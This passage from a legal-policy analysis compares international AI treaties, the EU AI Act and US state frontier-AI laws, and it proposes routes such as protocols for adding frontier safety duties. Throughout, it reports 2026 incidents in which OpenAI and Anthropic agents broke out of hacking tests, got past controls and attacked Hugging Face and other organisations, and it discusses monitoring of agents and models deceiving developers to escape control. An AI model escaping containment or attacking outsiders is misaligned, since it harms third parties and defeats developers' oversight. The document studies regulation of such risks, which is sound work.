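The virus comparison shows why a regulator would want the power to act, but it fits the Act's wording badly. Placing a model on the market or putting a system into service means supplying it or using it for its intended purpose, and neither happens when an agent breaks out of a test. The exception for real-world testing helps little, because the Act defines such testing as a planned exercise to gather data on a system outside the laboratory. The UK institute's test comes closer to that definition than the companies' tests do. On the prototype alone, Scannell seems to have the better argument.

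The Commission has a stronger case based on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was already public, so OpenAI had to assess and reduce its systemic risks, including those that stem from development. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models could extend this argument to the prototype. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run (the first and longest stage of training), and whatever the provider later develops from that run counts as the same model. If the prototype came from the same run as a model on sale, the Commission could treat it as a version of that model. OpenAI has described the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which doesn't establish whether they share a run. The AI Office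 could request documents to find out.

The Commission's power to fine model providers began on 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's four cases. Both companies could also argue that it cannot fine them for earlier conduct, even though the duties had already applied for a year. The Commission would have a stronger case over failures that continued into August, such as an out-of-date risk assessment, or over an incomplete reply to its requests.

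The EU code of practice gives companies five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and announced this the next day. Anthropic identified its first three cases on 24 July, told the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. If the code's deadline applied, Anthropic's report was due by 29 July. Neither company's announcement mentions a report to the AI Office, though either may have sent one privately.

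The uncertainty about the AI Act is also a problem for the EU under the Convention, because the EU relies on the Act to apply the treaty to companies. If Article 3(3) of the Convention covers a dangerous test and the Act exempts it, the EU will need other laws to meet its duty. Data protection law would apply where an agent took personal data. Criminal hacking laws would be less useful, since they usually require intent and the developers did not want their agents to attack outsiders. Civil claims may test this question first in the United States, where a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

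### What the G7 Code and the UNESCO Recommendation would have asked

The Code has no research exemption, and it covers testing more directly than the other two texts. Anthropic and OpenAI were following Action 1 when they tested their models for offensive cyber capabilities, but their test environments were not as secure as it calls for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence where it needed several. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not apply the safeguards on its released models to all its internal tests.

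Action 4, on sharing information, would have applied even to the prototype, unlike the actions that begin with release. Both companies shared information fairly well once they had investigated, publishing long accounts and asking METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent review. Anthropic's agreement with METR initially runs for eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information. But the Code left OpenAI free to decide whether the warning signs of late May were worth reporting.

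The UNESCO Recommendation covers prototypes because its definition of the AI lifecycle includes research. Its principles on safety, investigation and redress fit the incidents, but they include no advice on containing a model during a test. The United States was not among the states that adopted the Recommendation, but an organisation in France or Japan whose systems an agent had damaged could at least remind its own government that it adopted the text in 2021.

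### How much developers use unreleased models themselves

A hacking test lasts hours or days, but a developer may use an unreleased model for months in ordinary work such as writing software, analysing experiments or helping to train the next model. Unlike in testing, the developer relies on the model's work. Internal use also gives the model access that few customers' models have, such as to the developer's own code and computing clusters.

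Developers now do this on a large scale, though they publish few comparable figures. Anthropic reports that by early April 2026 its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional ways of controlling access and monitoring activity. It has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of agents based on its most advanced models. OpenAI was already monitoring a "significant majority" of its staff's use of coding agents before the Hugging Face incident, but the monitors did not run on the tests that went wrong. It now requires monitoring of reasoning in all training and tests where models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For its newer Astra-class models, the requirement covers all work with tools.

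Employees can have a less protected model than customers do. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure in the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT. A company may have good reasons to leave these out of some internal work, but a rule that applies only from release will not require it to use them there.

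Some developers assess internal use without waiting for a release. In October 2025 METR (2025) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage from internal and external use of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. This is useful evidence that a company can assess such risks and show the assessment to outsiders. It is weaker evidence about the risk itself, because the argument depends on the company knowing how its models behave, and Anthropic's later tests missed the recklessness that its 2026 incidents revealed.

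### Laws that apply to internal use

The first issue under the Convention is whether internal use is "research and development". When a company's model screens its job applicants or writes the software behind its paid service, the company is using the model as a tool. The commentary lists putting a system into use separately from supplying it, which suggests that a company can deploy a system without giving it to anyone. But "made available" normally implies that one party provides something to another. Treating internal use as deployment suits the treaty's purpose better, because an applicant rejected by an unreleased model needs the same protection as one rejected by a commercial product. Even on that reading, the Convention would leave out most internal coding, because little of it could interfere with anyone's rights.

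Under recital 97 of the AI Act, the duties on general-purpose models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for offering a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only summarises staff meetings might qualify, but one that writes and maintains the code of a chatbot with millions of users might not, since the service could depend on it. The recital has no test for "essential", so a developer that uses a model across its whole business could describe the same work as essential or not.

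California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, is unusual in explicitly mentioning internal use of AI models. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which broadly means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its safeguards before it releases a model "or use[s] it extensively internally". It must also cover the risk that a model in internal use will get around oversight.

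These developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The office therefore regularly receives information about models that nobody outside the company can use, which none of the three international texts provides for. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The law's definition of deployment also avoids the problem with outside testers, because it excludes giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation.

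SB 53 is much less useful for incidents like those of 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke the behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking rather than deception, so a lawyer could argue that the deception rule applied. The harder question is whether breaking into Hugging Face showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. If it did not, OpenAI had no duty under this rule to report it.

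## Frontier safety duties compared with the three texts

Frontier safety duties aim to prevent very large harm from the most capable models, such as help with weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. SB 53 is one of several recent texts that contain such duties. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, gave the White House voluntary commitments that covered testing for biological and cyber risks and protecting unreleased model weights. In May 2024 a larger, international group of companies accepted a fuller set of duties, including thresholds for severe risk. The EU and some American states have since made some of these duties compulsory.

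### The Seoul Commitments

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai also agreed to them, but have not reported under the G7 Code. Each of the 16 promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. More organisations had joined by that month, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

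AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under these commitments, a company assesses a model's risks across the lifecycle, including before release. It decides in advance at what level a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless reduced, and explains how it chose that level. It then describes the safeguards that will keep the risk below the threshold and what it will do if a model reaches the threshold. If safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

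Suppose a company sets its threshold for biological weapons at a model that could guide someone with a basic science degree through making a dangerous virus. If tests show that a new model can do this, the company may still release it with filters that block such requests, provided it judges that the filters work. A competitor that sets its threshold at a model that can invent a new virus unaided could release an equally capable model without filters and still keep its promise.

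At the end of the summit, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The Convention could not draw on either agreement, because the Council of Europe's ministers had adopted it four days before the companies' announcement. The G7 has not revised its Code since 2023.

The commitments' one link to treaties is that companies' thresholds should "align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". If Canada ratified the Convention and it entered into force, the Canadian developer Cohere would have to consider it when setting its thresholds. This would have little effect at present, because the Convention sets no thresholds.

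### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will make companies legally accountable for keeping their own promises when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as SB 53, and counts any later fine-tuning towards the computing power threshold. As in California, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If a company breaks its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company whose framework ruled out releasing a model above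 a certain level of risk would therefore break the law by releasing such a model.

The company could avoid this by changing the framework first. It must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, so customers could already be using the model by the time anyone outside the company learned that the threshold had moved.

The stricter bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act has no such rule. The amendments brought the Act closer to California's law and defined large developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

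Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. Members of the public can report incidents too. But the theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a theft would not have to report it until somebody was hurt, and by then the thieves could have been running the model on their own computers for months.

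New York is preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. On 17 November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit, and an office in the state's financial regulator has opened a register of large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul has said that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The Act does not expressly empower any authority to restrict or withdraw a model. The office may make rules to implement the Act, but a court might well find that this power does not allow it to require a kill switch.

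### Nine duties for the deployment stage

The nine duties below recur in different combinations in the Seoul Commitments, the state laws, the EU's rules for models with systemic risk, and companies' own safety policies.

1. Dangerous-capability tests before release. The developer measures whether a model could, for example, help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Under the RAISE Act, large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model.
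2. A threshold above which release stops. The Seoul Commitments contain this duty. The RAISE Act requires companies to define thresholds but not to stop at them, unless their own frameworks do.
3. Cover for internal use. The developer assesses the risks of a model that only its own staff use. California and New York both require this.
4. Safeguards kept working in use. If users find a way round a filter, the developer notices and repairs it. The Seoul companies promised to monitor whether their safeguards remained adequate.
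5. Security of weights. The developer protects the model's parameters from hackers and its own staff.
6. New tests after major changes. The EU code of practice requires a new assessment before customers get the changed model. In New York, a substantially modified model needs a new public report.
7. Incident reports with deadlines. The deadline is 72 hours in New York and between 2 and 15 days under the EU code. The Seoul Commitments have none.
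8. Power to restrict or withdraw a model. Unlike the other eight duties, this one falls on governments, which must give an authority the power to act when a developer will not. The European Commission has this power.
9. Outside verification. Someone independent of the developer checks its tests or its compliance. The Seoul companies agreed only to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part.

Illinois has the strictest American rule on outside verification. Its July 2026 law is the first in the country to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your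 Work*, 2026), so a company with a lax framework could pass every audit.

### How the three texts compare

In the table, "binding" means that once the Convention is in force, its Parties would have to take measures on the subject. "Voluntary" means that the text recommends the duty but does not legally require it. "Arguable" means that one could read the duty into the text, but a government or company could reasonably disagree.

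| Duty | Convention | Recommendation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests before release | Arguable | Arguable | Voluntary |
| Threshold above which release stops | Absent | Absent | Arguable |
| Cover for internal use | Arguable | Voluntary | Arguable |
| Safeguards kept working in use | Binding, for risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Voluntary | Voluntary |
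| Security of weights | Arguable | Arguable | Voluntary |
| New tests after major changes | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
| Incident reports with deadlines | Absent | Absent | Reports voluntary, deadlines absent |
| Power to restrict or withdraw a model | Arguable | Absent, except for public authorities' own uses | Absent |
| Outside verification | Absent, though the commentary mentions it as an option | Voluntary | Voluntary |

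Only one of the 27 entries is binding. Article 16 of the Convention requires Parties to have measures to mitigate risks and monitor them throughout the AI system's lifecycle. For example, if a phrase that defeats a chatbot's filters spreads online, a Party would need some rule or practice that leads the developer to find out and respond. However, a Party that chooses "other appropriate measures" for companies need not apply Article 16 to them.

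The two entries on testing are only arguable for the Convention because Article 16 requires tests "where appropriate" and the Convention does not say what a test must look for. A government could hardly call it inappropriate to test a model that might help with biological weapons, but it could accept a test of whether the model's answers are accurate and polite. The Recommendation has a similar weakness. The Code is much clearer because it names weapons and offensive cyber capabilities among the risks developers should examine.

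The argument that the Convention requires a power to withdraw models rests on Article 26, which requires each Party to have independent bodies that oversee compliance with it and have the powers they need. A body that could only write to the developer of a dangerous system would arguably lack those powers. The drafting history weakens this reading, because the first public draft gave national authorities a procedure that could lead to a ban on a system, and the negotiators removed that procedure from the next draft.

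The Code matches the list most closely in technical content, but it is voluntary. The Convention is legally binding but includes hardly any of that content. A government could combine the two by requiring large developers to carry out the Code's actions on testing and security, and reporting this to the other Parties as one of its measures under Article 16. Neither text prevents or requires this.

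### Mass-casualty risk and the right to life

The Convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and no article mentions weapons or mass deaths. The best argument that it covers them relies on the right to life. Article 4 requires Parties to keep AI activities consistent with their existing human rights obligations, and the Council of Europe's commentary lists the main treaties that contain those obligations. The right to life appears in both the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds all 46 member states of the Council, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which also binds the AI treaty's non-European signatories.

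The right to life obliges states to do more than refrain from killing. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul buried nearby homes and killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned the authorities about the gas. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life. The court said that states must regulate dangerous activities, including their licensing, operation, security and supervision, whether or not the state itself runs them. A law on frontier models could reasonably cover the same four subjects.

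The duty can also protect the general public. In 2017 the court found that Russia had violated the right to life because its authorities had fairly specific warnings of an attack before the 2004 Beslan school siege, in which more than 330 people died, and did too little to prevent it.

Applied to AI, the argument is that a model able to guide a user through making a pathogen creates a known danger to life, which the state can reduce by regulating the developer. On this reading, the danger is a risk to human rights under Article 16 of the AI treaty, and because measures must reflect the severity of possible harm, measures against this danger should be among the strictest a Party adopts. The commentary gives this reading some support. The drafters wanted to cover "not only current but future risks", and they named the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 among the political texts that inspired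 them. In that declaration, 28 countries and the EU warned of catastrophic harm from the most capable models.

Opponents can cite the same commentary. Its examples of serious risks are discrimination, gender inequality, damage to democratic processes, harm to dignity and autonomy, and repression by states. A passage on digital literacy lists "malicious or criminal use" of AI among "other societal harms", separately from adverse impacts on human rights. This remark about training courses is probably not enough to show that the drafters excluded a criminal's use of a chatbot from human rights matters, but it gives little support to a duty to test models for weapons risks.

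A more serious objection is that the AI treaty creates no new human rights obligations. If the right to life already obliges a state to regulate frontier models, it does so without the treaty, and if it doesn't, the treaty cannot extend it. However, the treaty adds its own duties to assess, monitor and document risks. A Party would have to carry out the duties in Article 16 for the risks that the right to life covers. A Party that had never examined weapons risks would then have a specific failure to answer for, even if nobody had died.

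Another difficulty is that a state is generally responsible only for dangers that it knew or should have known about. Turkey had an expert report about one particular rubbish tip, whereas a government could call an AI-assisted pandemic speculative, since experts disagree about how much a model adds to what a determined person can find elsewhere. The RAISE Act partly reflects this point, as it excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form. But developers now publish assessments of their own models. If a company reports that a new model has crossed its threshold for biological weapons, the government of the country where the company is based can no longer easily say that it did not know.

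The right to life also has geographical limits, because states owe the duty to protect it mainly to people within their jurisdiction. A model developed in one country could contribute to an attack in another. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a climate case that six young Portuguese people had brought against 32 countries besides their own, because the applicants were not within those countries' jurisdiction. A Lisbon resident who sued the UK over a model developed in London would probably face the same obstacle.

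Finally, some frontier risks do not involve deaths. New York's definition of catastrophic risk includes more than $1 billion in property damage, and a model that evades its developer's control might injure nobody for a long time. The right to life is a fairly good basis for rules on biological and chemical weapons and on attacks that could shut down hospitals or water supplies, but a weak basis for rules on loss of control itself. No court appears to have ruled on how the right applies to frontier models, and even a favourable ruling would probably require adequate regulation rather than any particular test.

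### Rules on uses and rules on capabilities

Article 16(4) of the Council of Europe convention requires Parties to consider bans and moratoriums on "uses" of AI that they regard as incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Frontier safety duties depend instead on what a model can do, whatever its purpose. Only a user can break a ban on designing pathogens with AI, and such a ban is unlikely to deter someone planning a biological attack, which is already a serious crime. A rule against releasing, without adequate safeguards, a model that can help design pathogens applies to the developer, before any attacker has access.

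The same problem affects risk assessment. Under Article 16(2), measures must take account of a system's context and intended use. This works for a tool that sorts benefit claims. But the developer of a general-purpose chatbot might describe its intended use as helping people with writing, research and programming. An assessment limited to that description would not cover weapons. A Party could avoid this by also requiring developers to consider foreseeable misuse, as the Seoul companies promised to do in 2024.

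One could also argue that releasing a model is itself a use of AI. A Party that considered it incompatible with the right to life to release a model to the public without certain safeguards would then have to assess the need for a ban. But the commentary lists making a system available separately from its deployment and operation, and discusses bans in terms of "a particular use". Parties would need this argument only to show that another Party had to act, because Article 22 lets them choose to give more protection than the Convention requires.

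Two laboratories could disagree about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because test results depend on which tools the model has, how long it runs and how skilled the testers are. Legislators often use training computation instead because anyone with the developer's records can count it, but a company might then build a smaller model that is just as dangerous and falls below the computation threshold.

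The Seoul definition of frontier AI covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, rather than setting a fixed numerical threshold. A model could therefore drop out of the definition when better ones appear, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker as before.

Restrictions based on capability can also burden legitimate users. A model that finds software flaws is useful to a hospital's security team as well as to a criminal, and a ban on releasing it would deprive both. Most company frameworks deal with this by combining capability-based and use-based rules. A capability test determines whether a model needs extra safeguards, which then limit how people can use it, for example by giving the full version only to verified security researchers.

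The second part of this method would fit easily within Article 16 of the Convention. The article has no equivalent of the first part, so each Party would have to decide which capabilities should trigger the safeguards.

### How much care "graduated" measures require

Article 1(2) requires measures to be "graduated and differentiated" according to the severity and probability of harm. The commentary leaves each Party to balance the competing interests, taking into account factors such as its "national agenda for artificial intelligence". A country that hopes to attract AI companies may therefore consider that goal when deciding how strictly to regulate them.

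Probability is harder to estimate for rare disasters than for everyday harm. A regulator can estimate how often a recruitment tool wrongly rejects applicants by checking a sample of its decisions, but nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted pandemics. Suppose one government puts the annual chance of an attack that kills a million people at 1 in 10,000. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, which would justify considerable spending on prevention. If another government puts the chance at 1 in 1,000,000, the expected toll is one death a year, and that government may decide that published guidance is enough. Both could truthfully tell the other Parties that they had graduated their measures according to severity and probability.

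The commentary also says that assessments should consider how long harm lasts and whether it can be reversed, which favours strict rules on anything that could kill large numbers of people. But assessments may also consider projected benefits to society, so a government could claim that a powerful model will speed up medical research and save more lives than it endangers. The commentary does not say how to weigh harms against benefits.

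Poor supervision of welfare tools mostly harms claimants in the country responsible, whereas poor supervision of a frontier developer could also harm people in other countries. The developer's customers may be anywhere, and so may the victims if someone steals the model. The least careful country with a frontier developer could therefore determine the level of risk for all the others. A common minimum would address this, but the Convention provides one only for procedure.

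The state laws leave companies discretion similar to what the Convention leaves its Parties. New York does not specify how much help with a weapon is too much, and each developer sets its own thresholds. The main differences are that New York's law requires the developer to publish its decision and the attorney general can penalise the company for ignoring it. Under the Convention, a Party's choice of measures is public only to the extent that its legislation and reports reveal it.

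### Is a rights-based lifecycle approach the better basis?

Supporters of the Convention's approach can argue that harm depends on context as much as on the model, because customers connect models to tools that pre-release tests did not cover. Duties that continue while a model is in use can address these new connections. The 2026 incidents support this view to some extent, since the models caused damage in test environments with faulty containment and reduced safeguards. A rule based only on the models' capabilities would not have covered those faults.

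The approach also covers harms that the frontier laws exclude by definition. New York and California both require the harm in a catastrophic risk to arise "from a single incident". If a companion chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over two years, each would probably be a separate incident, so the total would not count towards the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Convention has no such threshold. It also requires Parties to provide remedies for human rights violations, whereas the RAISE Act gives injured people no right to sue under it.

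Critics can reply that a regulator responsible for everything will concentrate on what it sees most often. An authority with 40 inspectors supervising recruitment tools, credit scoring, welfare systems and chatbots would receive thousands of complaints from rejected applicants, but none from the future victims of a pandemic. If it sets its priorities by complaints, which is a sensible way to deal with common harms, it may never test a frontier model. It may also lack staff who could do so, because few public bodies have the expertise to judge whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen.

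The Convention's reliance on repeated assessment can be criticised on related grounds, because learning from harm works when the early cases are small. A city can correct a faulty welfare tool and repay the people it wronged, but after a successful biological attack an updated risk assessment comes too late. The drafters recognised that some risks "can only be effectively addressed at the design stage", yet the Convention exempts much of the research done before release.

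Separate frontier duties would also cost governments relatively little. Few companies meet New York's thresholds for computing power and revenue, so a small specialist team could supervise them all without taking inspectors away from welfare offices. Governments already make a similar distinction when they license nuclear reactors under special rules and leave most workplaces to general safety law, although both sets of rules protect lives.

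The critics have the better argument about very large harms, but it supports adding frontier duties to the lifecycle approach more than replacing it. The EU already combines the two, with one set of rules for high-risk uses and another for the most capable models. How much lifecycle duties could help prevent a disaster depends largely on whether smaller failures come first. OpenAI had one in late May, when an agent got past its controls. A duty to report that event within days could have given a regulator the chance to ask for better containment before the July attack on Hugging Face.

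## Legal routes for adding frontier safety duties

Governments that want to combine frontier duties with the lifecycle approach could do so in five ways. The Parties to the Convention could recommend a reading of Article 16 that covers frontier models, amend the treaty, or attach a protocol to it. The G7 could revise its Code. A group of states could negotiate a separate treaty. The routes differ mainly in how many governments have to agree and whether the result would be binding.

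### How the Parties would supervise one another

Article 24 requires each Party to report to the Conference of the Parties. If the Convention entered into force on 1 April 2027, the first reports would be due by 1 April 2029. The Conference decides what form the reports take, so without changing the treaty it could ask every Party how it supervises developers of frontier models. A government with nothing to report would have to tell the other Parties so. However, the Convention does not provide for anyone to check the reports or require Parties to publish them.

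The Conference has no fixed timetable. The Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes it "whenever necessary", and must do so if the Committee of Ministers or a majority of the Parties asks. The Conference has a year from the Convention's entry into force to agree its rules of procedure. Under Article 23 it can also propose ways to bring in outside experts, whom it would need to discuss frontier models seriously.

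Day-to-day supervision falls to the independent national bodies that Article 26 requires. Under the Council of Europe's commentary, governments can expand existing bodies or create new ones, and can place an oversight unit inside a government department if it is separate enough from the officials concerned. A Party could therefore give the work to its data protection authority, though that authority may have no expertise in pathogens. It could also use a specialist body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, provided that body had legal powers over developers.

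If two Parties disagree about what the Convention requires, Article 29 obliges them to seek a settlement by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. They can ask the Conference to help, but its opinion would not bind them, and the Convention gives no court power to decide the dispute. A Party that thought another was failing to oversee a dangerous developer could complain and perhaps embarrass that Party.

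A Party can also leave with between three and four months' notice under Article 35. That is short for a treaty, but it may not be too short for AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice for an agreement that caps training compute, so that a member can leave before a rival outside the agreement finishes a comparable data centre. The fastest builders have needed about four months. In an earlier survey of 86 international agreements, only about 28% had a notice period of four months or less. The drawback is that a developer facing an unwelcome duty would need to persuade its government only once, and the duty could lapse before the next model was ready.

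### A Conference recommendation on Article 16

The quickest route through the treaty is for the Conference to recommend how to interpret the Convention. It could advise Parties to make developers of general-purpose models assess foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and to treat tests for weapons and hacking abilities as "appropriate" before the release of a frontier model. It could also recommend treating a developer's extensive internal use of a model as making it available, which would take that use out of the research exemption.

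Under the commentary, such recommendations are not legally binding, but Parties should take them into account in good faith as a joint expression of opinion. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also requires anyone interpreting a treaty to consider later agreements between its parties about its meaning. In 2014 the International Court of Justice refused to treat certain resolutions of the International Whaling Commission as such agreements because Japan, a party to the whaling treaty, had not supported them. A unanimous recommendation on frontier models would therefore probably carry much more weight than one adopted over objections.

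The Conference has not yet settled what majority a recommendation needs. If a simple majority were enough and the EU got the 27 votes it wants, the EU could adopt any recommendation alone while the Convention had few Parties. The other Parties could then dismiss the recommendation as the EU's own view.

A recommendation by the Conference of the Parties can only interpret the convention's text. The Conference could hardly interpret Article 16 as including a duty to stop a release at a certain threshold, because the article contains no such duty. It also could not extend the treaty to all training. A Party that had chosen "other appropriate measures" for companies could also argue that Article 16 did not apply to its developers.

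### An amendment

Article 28 allows any Party, the Committee of Ministers or the Conference to propose an amendment. The Conference gives its opinion on proposals from the other two, and the Committee of Ministers may then approve the text. Every Party must then accept the amendment, which enters into force 30 days after the last acceptance.

Under this procedure, the states that vote on an amendment are not the same as the Parties that must accept it. The Committee of Ministers consists of the Council of Europe's 46 member states, so France and Germany would vote on an amendment although neither would be a Party in its own right. Canada and Japan would have no vote at that stage even if they had joined, but each could later block the amendment by not accepting it. A government could do this without formally refusing, by leaving the text waiting for a parliamentary vote that is never held.

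Amending the Convention would be easiest soon after it entered into force, when only five Parties might need to agree. Each new Party would add another possible veto. The drafters intended the procedure mainly for minor procedural and technical changes, and expected governments to make major changes through an amending protocol, a treaty that changes an earlier one. Protocols can also be slow to take effect. In 2018 the Council of Europe opened one to modernise its 1981 data protection convention. It needed ratification by every Party or, after five years, by 38 of them, and was still not in force at the end of 2025.

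### An additional protocol

An additional protocol leaves the original treaty as it is and binds only the states that ratify the new text. No article of the Convention explains how to make one, but the preamble allows for "further instruments to address specific issues", and Article 23 lets the Parties consider supplementing the treaty. Under the Council of Europe's general rules, the Committee of Ministers can open a new treaty for signature if two-thirds of the votes cast are in favour and those votes are also a majority of all members. If all 46 states voted, 31 would have to agree. The 27 EU countries would need four others, and any 16 states could block the text.

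The negotiators would decide how many ratifications the protocol needed. They could write a scope clause covering models as well as systems, and internal use and testing as well as release. Without such a clause, the protocol might inherit the Convention's research exemption and miss a case like OpenAI's prototype. The negotiators could not cover military AI, which is outside the Council of Europe's remit, and would have to connect the new duties to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That connection would be hardest to make for duties concerned only with loss of control.

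Protocols are normally open only to states that have joined the parent treaty. A protocol ratified by the EU, the UK, Norway and Canada would cover Google DeepMind's work in London, Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. It could also affect American developers indirectly, since they sell their models in all these places and a Party could make market access conditional on testing. It would not govern what those developers do in the United States, where most frontier training takes place.

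China would be harder to bring in. Among non-European states, the Committee of Ministers invited only those that share the Council of Europe's "values and aims" to the negotiations. Eleven took part, but China did not. Six of the eleven (Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru) have not signed but can still do so without an invitation. China would need an invitation under Article 31, which requires a two-thirds majority in the Committee of Ministers and the consent of every Party. The same rule applies to India and South Korea, though they would probably meet less resistance.

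### What happened to three earlier protocols

Other framework treaties have acquired protocols with very different results. The table shows the state of three of them in 2025.

| Framework treaty | Protocol | Time from adoption to entry into force | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 15 months | Every UN member state |
| World Health Organization's tobacco convention, 2003 | Protocol on illicit trade, 2012 | Almost 6 years | About 70 of more than 180 parties to the convention |
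| Council of Europe's biomedicine convention, 1997 | Protocol banning human cloning, 1998 | About 3 years | About half of the Council's member states |

The most encouraging precedent is the ozone treaty, the Vienna Convention, which was even vaguer than the AI convention about what countries had to do. Governments agreed to cooperate on research and exchange information, but did not agree to limit any chemical. In May 1985, two months after the Vienna Convention was adopted, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, a year before the Vienna Convention entered into force. Supporters of a frontier protocol would therefore not have to wait for the AI convention's three missing ratifications before starting talks.

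The first version of the Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the 1990s. Later versions phased out almost all of them. It helped that a small number of companies made the chemicals, and that the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits as substitutes became feasible. Officials could also count production in tonnes. Parties restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so there was little to gain from not joining. From 1990, a fund also helped poorer countries with the costs.

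Frontier AI has some of these features. Few companies train the most capable models, and regulators can measure computing power, though it is only a rough guide to danger. Parties could restrict the sale of models from countries outside the protocol. But a more capable model has no substitute in the way that refrigerants did. A developer that holds back gives up what its competitors are selling, so its government has more reason to fear being the only one to comply.

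The Montreal Protocol lets its Parties vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind every Party without further ratification. A similar procedure would be particularly useful for AI. An AI protocol could fix its duties in the main text and let the Parties adjust the compute threshold or the list of required tests by the same kind of vote. Some parliaments would dislike giving up the power to approve these changes, but without the procedure, a threshold agreed in 2028 might be out of date before enough states had ratified it.

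The tobacco protocol was slow to take effect because its duties were expensive and their benefits depended on other countries. It requires governments to license manufacturers and set up systems for tracing cigarette packets, so that customs officers can find where smuggled goods left the legal trade. Many governments had to write new laws and buy new systems, and a tracing system is less useful if the neighbouring country has none. The protocol needed 40 ratifications, which took until 2018. The United States signed the parent convention in 2004 but never ratified it, so it cannot join the protocol.

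Most countries could ratify a frontier protocol at little expense, because only those with large developers would need expert supervisors and secure testing facilities. It might therefore gather ratifications quickly and still achieve little, since ratification by forty countries without a frontier developer would matter less than ratification by the UK alone.

The cloning protocol is the closest institutional match because it also belongs to the Council of Europe. Scientists in Scotland announced the birth of the cloned sheep Dolly in February 1997, and the protocol was open for signature by January 1998. Its central rule bans creating a human being genetically identical to another. Governments agreed to it easily because nobody was cloning people and few of them wanted to allow it. A ban on AI systems that nobody has yet built might be similarly easy to negotiate, but a duty to delay a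 profitable product would not be.

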